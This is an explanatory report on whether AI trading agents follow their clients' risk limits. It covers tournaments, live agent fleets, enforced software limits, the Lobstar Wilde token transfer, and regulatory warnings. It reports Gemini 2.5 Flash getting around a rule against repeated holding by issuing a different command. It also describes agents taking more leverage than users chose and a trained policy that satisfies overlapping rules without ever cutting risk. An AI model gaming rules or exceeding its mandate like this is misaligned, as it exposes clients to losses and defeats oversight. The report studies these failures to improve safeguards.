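In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, at a leverage of 20 to 1. Its account was worth $10,259, and it already held $12,387 of the cryptocurrency XRP. The bitcoin position alone was 6.5 times the value of the account. Assuming a volatility of 50% a year, even an investor with γ = 1 would want that much bitcoin only if bitcoin's expected excess return were more than 160% a year.

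In its written reasoning, Claude stressed sticking strictly to risk thresholds, but it had chosen them itself. Its bitcoin stop-loss allowed a loss of about $1,000, a tenth of the account. Its XRP stop-loss allowed a further loss of about $1,090 from the current price. Cryptocurrencies often fall together, and if both stops had triggered, the account would have lost about a fifth of its value.

Claude followed its exit plan on this trade. It chose to hold the bitcoin at 443 consecutive checks over almost 16 hours, until the price reached its target and software closed the position. The account stood at $12,296 shortly before that sale. But by the end of the season on November 3, it had fallen to $5,799, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The drawdown was at least 52.8%.

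Under the same prompt, the models took very different amounts of risk. Qwen3-Max consistently opened the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also finished first, with $12,231, while GPT-5 finished last with $4,126. A principal choosing an agent by final ranking would have picked the one that took the largest positions. Nof1 warns that a single short season can't identify the best model.

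Some early tests did include a firm rule, though it concerned activity rather than risk. Nof1 temporarily barred a model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time, used a different command to set a new trading plan, and then went back to holding. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. An agent could similarly get around a 10% cap on one stock by buying a fund that mostly holds that stock.

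The models also had trouble with their own plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans and closed positions early more often than the others. A small Qwen3 model set a profit target of 0.5% but wrote down a price that didn't match it. When it later detected the mismatch, it kept the position instead of taking the profit. GPT-5 expressed uncertainty about how to apply a phrase from its earlier plan. These failures look more like the miscalculations in LiveMACE than like deliberate risk-taking.

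The next season, in late 2025, came closer to testing a stated risk tolerance. According to ForkLog, the models traded American stocks in four contests. One contest, Monk Mode, emphasized preserving capital and managing risk. Another, Max Leverage, required high leverage in every trade, so we can't infer the models' preferences from the leverage they used in it.

*Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science project by Lu and Wang, compared Monk Mode with the ordinary contest. It reports that DeepSeek's average leverage was 9.4 in both. At that level, a fall of less than 11% in its holdings would wipe out the account. DeepSeek gained $730 in Monk Mode and lost $5,053 in the ordinary contest, but it paid 47% more in fees in Monk Mode, even though the instructions discouraged frequent trading. This is weak evidence, because some of the project's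 figures conflict and the identical leverage may be an error. If the leverage figures are right, DeepSeek did better in Monk Mode without reducing its leverage, so it would be a mistake to credit the better result to obedience.

### Risk settings chosen by users

In the two fleets of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, users did state how much risk they wanted. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 small cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in early 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) lists the five sliders that users could set: trading activity, asset risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. The second fleet traded perpetual futures from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices.

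In the second fleet, raising the risk slider by one level increased leverage by an average of 0.425, so going from the lowest level to the highest added only 1.7. If the middle setting corresponded to the fleet's median leverage of 5, users at the lowest setting got about 4.2 and those at the highest got about 5.9, or 1.4 times as much. By comparison, the investor with γ = 2 in the first section takes two and a half times as much risk as the one with γ = 5. The agents took more risk for users who chose higher settings, but they still used high leverage for users who chose the lowest.

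Agents responded more clearly when users wrote a specific leverage in their strategy text. The rank correlation between the leverage users named and the leverage agents used was 0.84, so users who asked for more leverage generally got more, though not necessarily the exact figure they named. In the first fleet, the sliders usually overrode the text but did not fully control behavior. At the lowest activity setting, agents traded in 3.95% of rounds when users insisted on trading in their text, and in 1.51% otherwise.

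The agents also took larger positions in riskier markets. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions from the second fleet into six groups by the volatility of the asset. The median position was $3,500 in the least volatile group and $5,000 in the most volatile, where prices moved 5.7 times as much. A typical hourly price move changed the position's value by about $11 in the least volatile group and $88 in the most volatile. An investor with a constant γ and the same expected return in both groups would have held about one thirty-second as much in the most volatile group as in the least volatile.

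Such positions can end in liquidation, where the exchange closes a position because losses have used up nearly all the money backing it. Liquidations ended 205 of the 6,400 positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. Trend-following agents with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum opened only about 11% of all positions but had 128 of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users who choose the top setting may also differ in other ways, so the slider may not be the cause. But someone who sees trading frequency as a matter of style could be choosing a much riskier agent. Liquidations would probably have been more common on the real exchange, which closes positions sooner than the simulated accounts did.

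Barton and colleagues hoped that agents would take less risk if they first calculated how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the rounds in which they opened a position, but their positions were no smaller than in other rounds. Liquidation followed in 5.8% of the rounds in which they stated it, compared with 1.2% of the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations. The researchers suggest that agents stated it more often when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

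The first fleet also exposed users to a risk that no individual setting covered. All its agents ran on the same model, and on March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. On 3,878 occasions over the 21 days, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. A user who chooses a small trade size can still lose money when hundreds of similar agents try to sell in the same small market at once.

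### Stops carried out by software

Hygentra's agents appear far more disciplined. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, examined 2,627 positions that four agents closed between February and August 2026. All four authors work for Hygentra, which sells the system, but they have published the trade records so that others can repeat their checks. Most of the positions were simulated at live prices, and the other 18% involved real orders on Hyperliquid, all after July 20.

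Each agent had a different strategy and declared a stop-loss whenever it opened a position. To measure discipline, Naja and colleagues calculated how much of the total loss fell within these stops. If a position with a 1% stop lost 1.2%, they counted 1 percentage point as inside the stop and 0.2 as outside. They found that 97.5% of the total loss was inside. The next-to-last column below counts losing trades that overshot their stops by more than 0.05 percentage points.

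| Strategy | Positions | Median stop | Losses within stops | Losing trades beyond stop | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 178 | 3.9% | 99.6% | 12.5% | +0.84% |
| Trend-following | 593 | 1.0% | 99.1% | 1.7% | +0.06% |
| Breakout | 349 | 1.0% | 98.1% | 7.5% | +0.03% |
| Momentum | 1,507 | 0.8% | 95.7% | 11.4% | −0.04% |

This is mostly evidence about software, because a trading engine opened and closed the positions. The models chose the asset, direction, stop and profit target within a framework that people had designed. In a simulation, the engine can close a position almost exactly at the declared price. Real orders can fill at worse prices, but the study's 97.5% figure combines simulated and real trades.

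Naja and colleagues also looked for loss chasing. The median stop was no wider after one or two losses than after a win, which they take as evidence that the agents did not increase their risk. But the amount at risk also depends on position size. With a 1% stop, a $1,000 position risks $10 and a $3,000 position risks $30. The records omit position size for about 89% of trades, so an agent could have tripled its positions after every loss and still passed this test. The stops also barely varied under any conditions, perhaps because the prompt largely fixed them.

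Another test checked whether the agents traded more often after losing. It compared the share of trades that followed a loss with the share of trades that lost money, and the two were almost equal. They have to be for an agent that holds one position at a time, because every trade except the last is followed by exactly one other. Such an agent would pass even if it waited a day after each win and a minute after each loss. The shares can differ more when an agent holds several positions at once, but a better test would measure the time between a loss and the next trade.

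The limit of five open positions is a clearer test. Naja and colleagues divided the trading into 24 runs, and the agents stayed within the limit in 23 of them. In the remaining run, the reversal agent, which had the best returns of the four agents, held as many as seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days. The paper describes the limit as enforced, but in that run the software either didn't enforce it or failed to. If the software enforced the limit in the other runs, they don't show whether the models would have respected it on their own.

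### Thirteen days without stops

From August 13 to 25, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration setting kept the engine from executing stop-losses and profit targets. This failure came closest to showing where Hygentra's discipline came from. If the models had been supervising their own positions, they might have noticed losses beyond the declared stops and closed the positions themselves.

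Naja and colleagues report no such rescues. Other software, which reconciles the company's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions during the outage. This suggests that the exits depended on the engine. It doesn't show that the models would have disregarded a stop, because the engine normally handled every exit and the models may have been unable to close a position. A fair test would give them that ability, tell them the automatic stops were off, and record what they did.

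The records from this period may also understate the overshoots. When the engine restarted, it logged old stops at their declared prices. If the market had already moved past those prices, the recorded loss would be smaller than a real account's. The outage lasted for 13 of the 38 days in which the agents placed real orders, leaving 25 days of evidence on how the stops worked with real money.

The outage happened to improve the results. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on both August 19 and August 21. Without the 30 affected trades, the sum of the trend-following agent's returns falls from 37.0 to 29.6 percentage points, and the breakout agent goes from a gain of 9.9 points to a loss of 4.7. The breakout agent's small profit therefore came from a period when its risk controls were not working. Naja and colleagues keep these trades in their main results because dropping them after seeing the outcome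 could introduce a different bias, but they also report the figures without them as a check.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The most widely reported accident of 2026 involved a payment, not a trade. In February, Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. Pash's announcement, quoted by HODL FM, says the agent's instruction was to "make no mistakes". The agent's public goal was to turn the money into $1 million. Even with fair bets, the chance of reaching $1 million would be at most 5%, so the goal implied a very high tolerance for risk.

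On February 22, a stranger on the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL, worth about $300, to pay a medical expense. The agent sent all its LOBSTAR, a cryptocurrency associated with the project. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the agent's own post valued the tokens at about a quarter of a million dollars. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. The tokens would have sold for less than either figure because few people were buying them. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*.

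Finance Magnates also reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. At the price implied by the $250,000 valuation, 52,439 tokens were worth about $250, which is close to the sum the stranger had requested and so supports this account. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that Pash blamed a session reset that erased the agent's memory of what its wallet held. The two accounts can both be true, since an agent that has no record of its balance is less likely to detect that a payment will empty the wallet.

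None of these accounts mentions a limit on payments or losses, and Finance Magnates found no published details of any safeguards. The transfer was plainly a mistake, but it did not break a stated risk limit, because "Make no mistakes" sets no amount that an agent could check before paying. A mandate covering only investments would not have applied to this gift, but a cap on outgoing payments, enforced by the wallet, would have blocked it whether the cause was faulty arithmetic or lost memory. Customers of ordinary brokers could face similar problems. Finder reviewed five platforms and found that all of them leave the customer with the risk of an agent's investment decisions.

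## Experiments on making agents comply

A payment cap in the wallet would have blocked the Lobstar Wilde transfer whatever caused it. Enforced limits like this are one of three remedies for agents that take the wrong amount of risk, along with clearer instructions and further training. Each remedy suits some of the four causes of failure (misreading, miscalculation, a competing goal and drift) better than others, and researchers have tested some remedies much more than the rest.

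### Clearer instructions

Clearer wording mainly reduces misreading, but it can also reduce drift or weaken a competing goal. When Arike and colleagues told models that profit was their "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared. Lee and colleagues prevented many bankruptcies by telling models outright that the slot machine loses money.

The wording of an instruction helps less when the model miscalculates, since Qwen3-Max had access to LiveMACE's 15% cap when it placed orders that broke it. An instruction also has to be present at the step where the model makes the decision, and the client's limits in PortBench were not.

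### OpenPM's typed limits

In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the limits to the model that chose the portfolio and also enforced them in software. Their agents managed a simulated $1 million, which they could keep in cash or invest in large American companies.

The client's mandate starts as a preset word or as free text. Software uses a fixed table to convert each preset word into portfolio limits. "Conservative" means at most 5% of the account in any one stock, at most 30 stocks, and at least 10% in cash. "Balanced" allows up to 10% per stock and up to 20 stocks, with no cash requirement, and "aggressive" allows up to 25% per stock and up to 10 stocks.

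A language model interprets free text such as "a cautious retiree" before trading begins. The model must fill in a form with the same fields as the preset table and state its confidence. The results are typed limits, meaning values in a fixed format that software can check. If the model's confidence is low or the text contradicts itself, the system flags the mandate and applies the balanced limits.

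Software then selects up to 50 stocks that are easy to trade. Six language-model analysts score each stock from −1 to 1, using evidence such as news and company filings. Another model, the constructor, uses these scores and the mandate to propose how much of the account to put in each stock. Finally, a conventional program called the critic cuts back anything in the proposal that exceeds the limits, and a simulator carries out the trades.

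### What the models proposed

Cai and colleagues checked the constructor's proposals before the critic changed them. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini each built 18 balanced portfolios, using six sets of analyst scores and three sizes of stock list. All 90 portfolios stayed within both limits. In 24 of them, the largest holding was exactly 10%.

This is a good result for prompt-level guidance, but the test was easy. Twenty equal holdings would be 5% each, half the cap. Every portfolio also started from cash on the same date, so the models did not have to combine new orders with existing holdings, a step that caused many of the breaches in LiveMACE. They also had no earlier losses to recover. Cai and colleagues caution against assuming that models would comply with tighter mandates.

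The critic still changed 37 of the 90 portfolios because they broke a separate limit on harder-to-trade stocks. The models had not been given this limit. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini built 33 of the 37. Counting every correction as disobedience would give a failure rate of 41%, although no model broke a limit it had been given.

A holding can also outgrow its limit after the purchase. One GPT-5 portfolio started with 8.5% of the account, or $85,000, in the chip maker Intel and held the shares for two months. They gained $104,000, bringing the holding to about $189,000, or 17% of the account. If the client meant the 10% cap to apply to market value, the software would have to keep checking the holding after the purchase.

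### Errors in translation

With typed limits, the constructor doesn't have to interpret "cautious". But the model that fills in the form can still misread the word, and the critic would then enforce the wrong limits on every trade. Cai and colleagues report no error rate for this step, and their portfolio tests used the balanced preset.

The closest measurements come from Takayanagi and colleagues and from Hens and Nordlie, who compared models with human experts (see the section on portfolio recommendations). Both studies used models that are now old, and neither asked a model to turn a client's words into portfolio limits.

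A fixed table can also set the wrong limits for a word like "conservative". OpenPM's conservative limits allow 90% of the account in shares, whereas PortBench's conservative mandate capped shares and cryptocurrencies together at 40%. With the stock figures used earlier, an investor would hold 90% in shares if γ were about 1.4, while the cautious investor with γ = 5 would hold 25%. A fall of 34%, as in 2020, would cost a retiree with 90% in shares about 31% of the account. The constructor could hold more cash, but the critic would not require it.

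The balanced default creates a similar risk, because a cautious client whose instructions are too vague gets twice the conservative limit on each stock and no cash minimum. A conservative default would be safer, since clients can ask for more risk later but cannot undo a loss.

Asking the client would be better than either default. The completed form is short enough for a client to read and correct before any trading, and spelling out consequences such as "up to 90% in shares" would make this easier. In Bakshi and colleagues' scripted test, asking about a surprising answer almost eliminated the effect of mistakes. OpenPM already flags unclear mandates and could ask the client when it does.

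### Training a policy to follow a mandate

Training could reduce the influence of a competing goal by changing the model's own goals. It might also reduce drift, because trained behavior remains when software shortens the conversation. In the most direct test, presented at a finance conference in November 2026, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues trained a program to divide money among ten funds under six rules (*Internalizing Investment Mandates*, 2026).

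The program is a small neural network, not a language model. It takes in 264 numbers, such as price indicators and a label for the state of the market, and outputs the share of the account to put in each fund. It learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. The researchers wrote the mandate as formulas, so the program never reads a client's words.

A separate statistical model labels each day as a bull market, a bear market or a crisis, and the limits depend on the label.

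| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Minimum in commodities | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Maximum concentration score | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The concentration score is the sum of the squared fractions of the account in each holding, so ten equal holdings score 0.10 and a single holding scores 1. No fixed portfolio can satisfy all the rules, because they require at least 40% in shares during the bull market and allow at most 30% during the crisis.

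At each training step, the researchers drew eight possible portfolios from the network and scored how nearly each one met the rules. They averaged these scores into an estimate P of the probability that the network would comply. In the main version, the network then learned to minimize

training loss = usual loss − 0.15 × log P

The extra term is zero when P = 1, about 0.10 when P = 0.5, and about 0.69 when P = 0.01. For comparison, the researchers trained another version by subtracting a penalty from its investment return whenever it broke a rule. The profit from a breach could then exceed the penalty.

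The networks trained on data up to 2020, and the test ran from January 2021 to May 2026. No software corrected the networks' choices. The figures for trained networks are averages over five training runs.

| Strategy | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for return | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 32.2% |
| Same, with the market label | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 29.4% |
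| Trained with a penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 22.9% |
| Trained on the mandate | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Equal split among the ten funds | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 20.2% |
| Software applying the rules directly | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 21.1% |

The networks trained only for return broke the concentration rule alone on 61% to 87% of days. The network trained on the mandate never broke that rule, and its other breaches were usually small, with a median of 4.6 percentage points.

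Training clearly changed the network's behavior, but it still broke a rule on 4.8% of days, or about 12 trading days a year. An equal split among the ten funds did almost as well without any training, with breaches on 7.2% of days. The trained network also broke a rule on a quarter of crisis days, because it was slow to sell shares. Late detection of the crisis explained about a third of these breaches. The breach rate on crisis days varied widely between training runs, so a principal who trained a single copy could get one that broke the rules much more often.

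The program that applied the rules directly had no breaches, and it had a higher return and a smaller drawdown than the trained network. It started from equal holdings and adjusted them to fit the day's limits. These results strongly support enforcement, although they don't show how well it would work on a language model's proposals. The test also ignored trading costs.

These results provide little evidence of how language models would respond to similar training. The closest evidence is that further training made small language models' answers match a target risk attitude on up to 98% of new lottery choices. A network trained on one client's formulas would also need retraining for a client with different limits. Yıldız and colleagues suggest making risk tolerance an adjustable input but have not tested this.

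### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

Enforced limits stop a bad order whatever its cause. The software rejects a 25% holding that exceeds the cap whether the agent misread the cap, added incorrectly, pursued more profit or drifted from its instructions. But it needs accurate account data, and it can't fix a limit if someone translated the client's risk tolerance into the wrong rule.

Wang and colleagues built Raven-Agent, a prediction-market agent that applies its limits in software. They tested it by replaying archived forecasts from real trading under five rules. The prices and forecasts were the same each time, so differences in the results came only from which bets each rule accepted and how much it staked. Here, a forecast's edge is the agent's probability minus the market price.

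| Trading rule | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Same bets, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 on each forecast with an edge above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on each bet that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Same checks, with quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

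The checks rejected bets with outdated prices, low confidence, too few traders, or too much money already on the same event. The 16 bets they removed from the original 58 had lost about $42 overall on $160 of stakes.

Staking in proportion to the edge did so badly because the largest edges were often the forecaster's worst mistakes. The Burnley bet in KellyBench had the same problem. The evidence for the best rule is more limited because it comes from 42 bets, some still unsettled. Resampling those bets gave a 95% range of 3.8% to 30.0% for the rule's return. A larger replay of 132 bets with fixed stakes returned 5.9%, with a range that included losses.

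The replay measures returns and can't show whether a rule respects a principal's risk tolerance, because nobody had stated one. The most profitable rule also staked the most money, almost twice as much as the rule that placed $10 on each of the same 42 bets. A cautious principal might reasonably prefer the smaller stakes despite the lower expected profit.

Quarter-Kelly sizing can still suggest large bets. In one archived proposal, Raven-Agent put the chance of the oil price staying below $100 at 82%, while the market price implied 34.6%. The suggested stake on this one contract was 18.1% of the bankroll. A 10% cap would have cut it by almost half.

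Few studies of trading agents measure whether the agent follows its client's instructions. Xia and colleagues counted how many of 80 trading systems reported sound practice in four areas: separating test data by date, including trading costs, accounting for companies that had disappeared from the market, and specifying how orders were filled. Between 47 and 50 did so in each area. These are all checks on whether the reported returns are believable, not on whether an agent did what its client asked.

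### Robinhood's agent accounts

Brokers offer simpler controls than OpenPM or Raven-Agent. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its trading platform. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the company added built-in agents for all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents they connected themselves.

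According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can trade only in its own account but can see the balances, positions and order history in all of the customer's accounts. Customers can limit how much a built-in agent trades at a time. Robinhood's product page adds that they can review each trade before the agent places it, a setting that is on by default. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers also get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

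The separate account is a simple way to express risk capacity. The client in the earlier example, who has $30,000 and owes $25,000 in tuition, could give the agent $5,000 and keep the rest elsewhere. The agent could then lose all $5,000 without touching the tuition money, even if it knew nothing about the bill. This works for ordinary share purchases. But Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the account balance would not limit the losses of an agent that could use them.

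The account doesn't specify how much risk the agent should take with the $5,000, and neither do the other controls. Suppose the principal from the first section, who has $10,000, limits each trade to $1,000. The agent could still place three $1,000 orders for the same stock and hold 30% of the account in it. It could also put $950 into each of ten chip makers. A principal who reviewed these orders one at a time might approve all ten, because each looks small.

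Approval also takes time and attention. Robinhood has announced a feature called Loops that lets agents trade continuously or overnight. A customer who uses it must either respond to approval requests at night or let the agent act alone. Notifications arrive after the trade, and disconnecting an agent prevents new orders but does not undo old ones. None of these controls lets the customer set a "moderate" risk tolerance, a maximum drawdown, or a limit on shares that tend to fall together. The customer can write these preferences in the instructions, but only as prompt-level guidance.

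### FINRA's warnings and liability for losses

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, and make decisions that are hard to trace. They may also mishandle sensitive data, lack specialist knowledge, or pursue a badly designed reward at investors' expense. Such a reward is a competing goal, and any of the four causes can lead an agent to exceed its user's authority.

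The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human oversight, how to record the agent's actions, and how to restrict its behavior. These suggestions create no new legal requirements, but FINRA's existing rules, including a firm's duty to supervise its business, still apply when the firm uses AI. A separate FINRA article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. This matters for risk mandates because interpreting a word such as "moderate" depends heavily on unstated understanding.

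FINRA goes further in its next annual report, published on December 7, 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA warns of agents drifting beyond their intended scope and compounding their own errors. The safeguards it suggests include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. Without that access, an agent could recommend trades but not place them. The advice is for brokerage firms, not for customers who connect agents to their personal accounts.

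Under Robinhood's terms, customers bear the losses from their agents' decisions and are responsible even for trades that an agent places without asking. The company states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the third-party agents that customers connect.

The law is less settled than these terms suggest. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong. Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that following an agent's suggestion is like following a friend's. If that view is correct, the duty of suitability that protects clients of human advisers may not cover an agent's choices. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers have questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, about the safety of agentic trading and its effect on investor protection.

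### The costs of enforced limits

An enforced limit is valuable to customers, who bear the losses, because it works even when no one knows why an agent failed. But it can block a sound trade. Suppose the investor with γ = 5 has $10,000, with $2,500 in stocks and the rest in cash. If stocks fall 40%, the account drops to $9,000, with $1,500 in stocks. If expected returns and volatility have not changed, this investor should buy another $750 of stocks to get back to 25%. A rule that stops all buying after a 10% drawdown would prevent this, leaving the investor with less risk than intended.

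The principal may still want that rule, because it would also restrain an agent that was chasing losses. Software can't detect loss-chasing from the drawdown alone. A more precise rule could allow purchases after a drawdown as long as stocks stayed at or below 25% of the portfolio. Each such exception makes the rules longer and gives the designer another chance to make a mistake.

Enforcement can also change a portfolio so much that it no longer reflects anyone's plan, as it did with GPT-5.5's Alphabet shares in Xue's experiment. Yıldız and colleagues consider enforcement essential for real trading, but argue that software would distort an agent's portfolio less if the agent had already learned the rules in training. They did not test training and enforcement together. Enforcement software can also fail, as it did during Hygentra's 13-day outage.

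An agent can also follow every rule and still defeat the preference behind the rules. In early experiments with a different set of limits, Yıldız and colleagues found that their networks held almost the same portfolio in bull markets, bear markets and crises. The allowed ranges overlapped, so one portfolio could satisfy them all. The researchers call this the safe-harbor effect.

If the crisis limit on shares in the table above were 45% instead of 30%, a portfolio with 42% in shares, 35% in bonds and 23% in commodities, spread evenly within each group, would satisfy every rule in every market. The client presumably wanted the agent to reduce risk in a crisis, but the agent could comply without selling any shares.

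The researchers trained networks on four sets of rules with increasing overlap. As the overlap grew, breaches fell from 4.8% of days to zero, but the difference in shareholdings between market conditions also shrank, from 26 percentage points to 1. The last network would rank best in a compliance report, although it had almost stopped responding to the market. Yıldız and colleagues point out that the people who write a mandate can check for such overlap before training begins.
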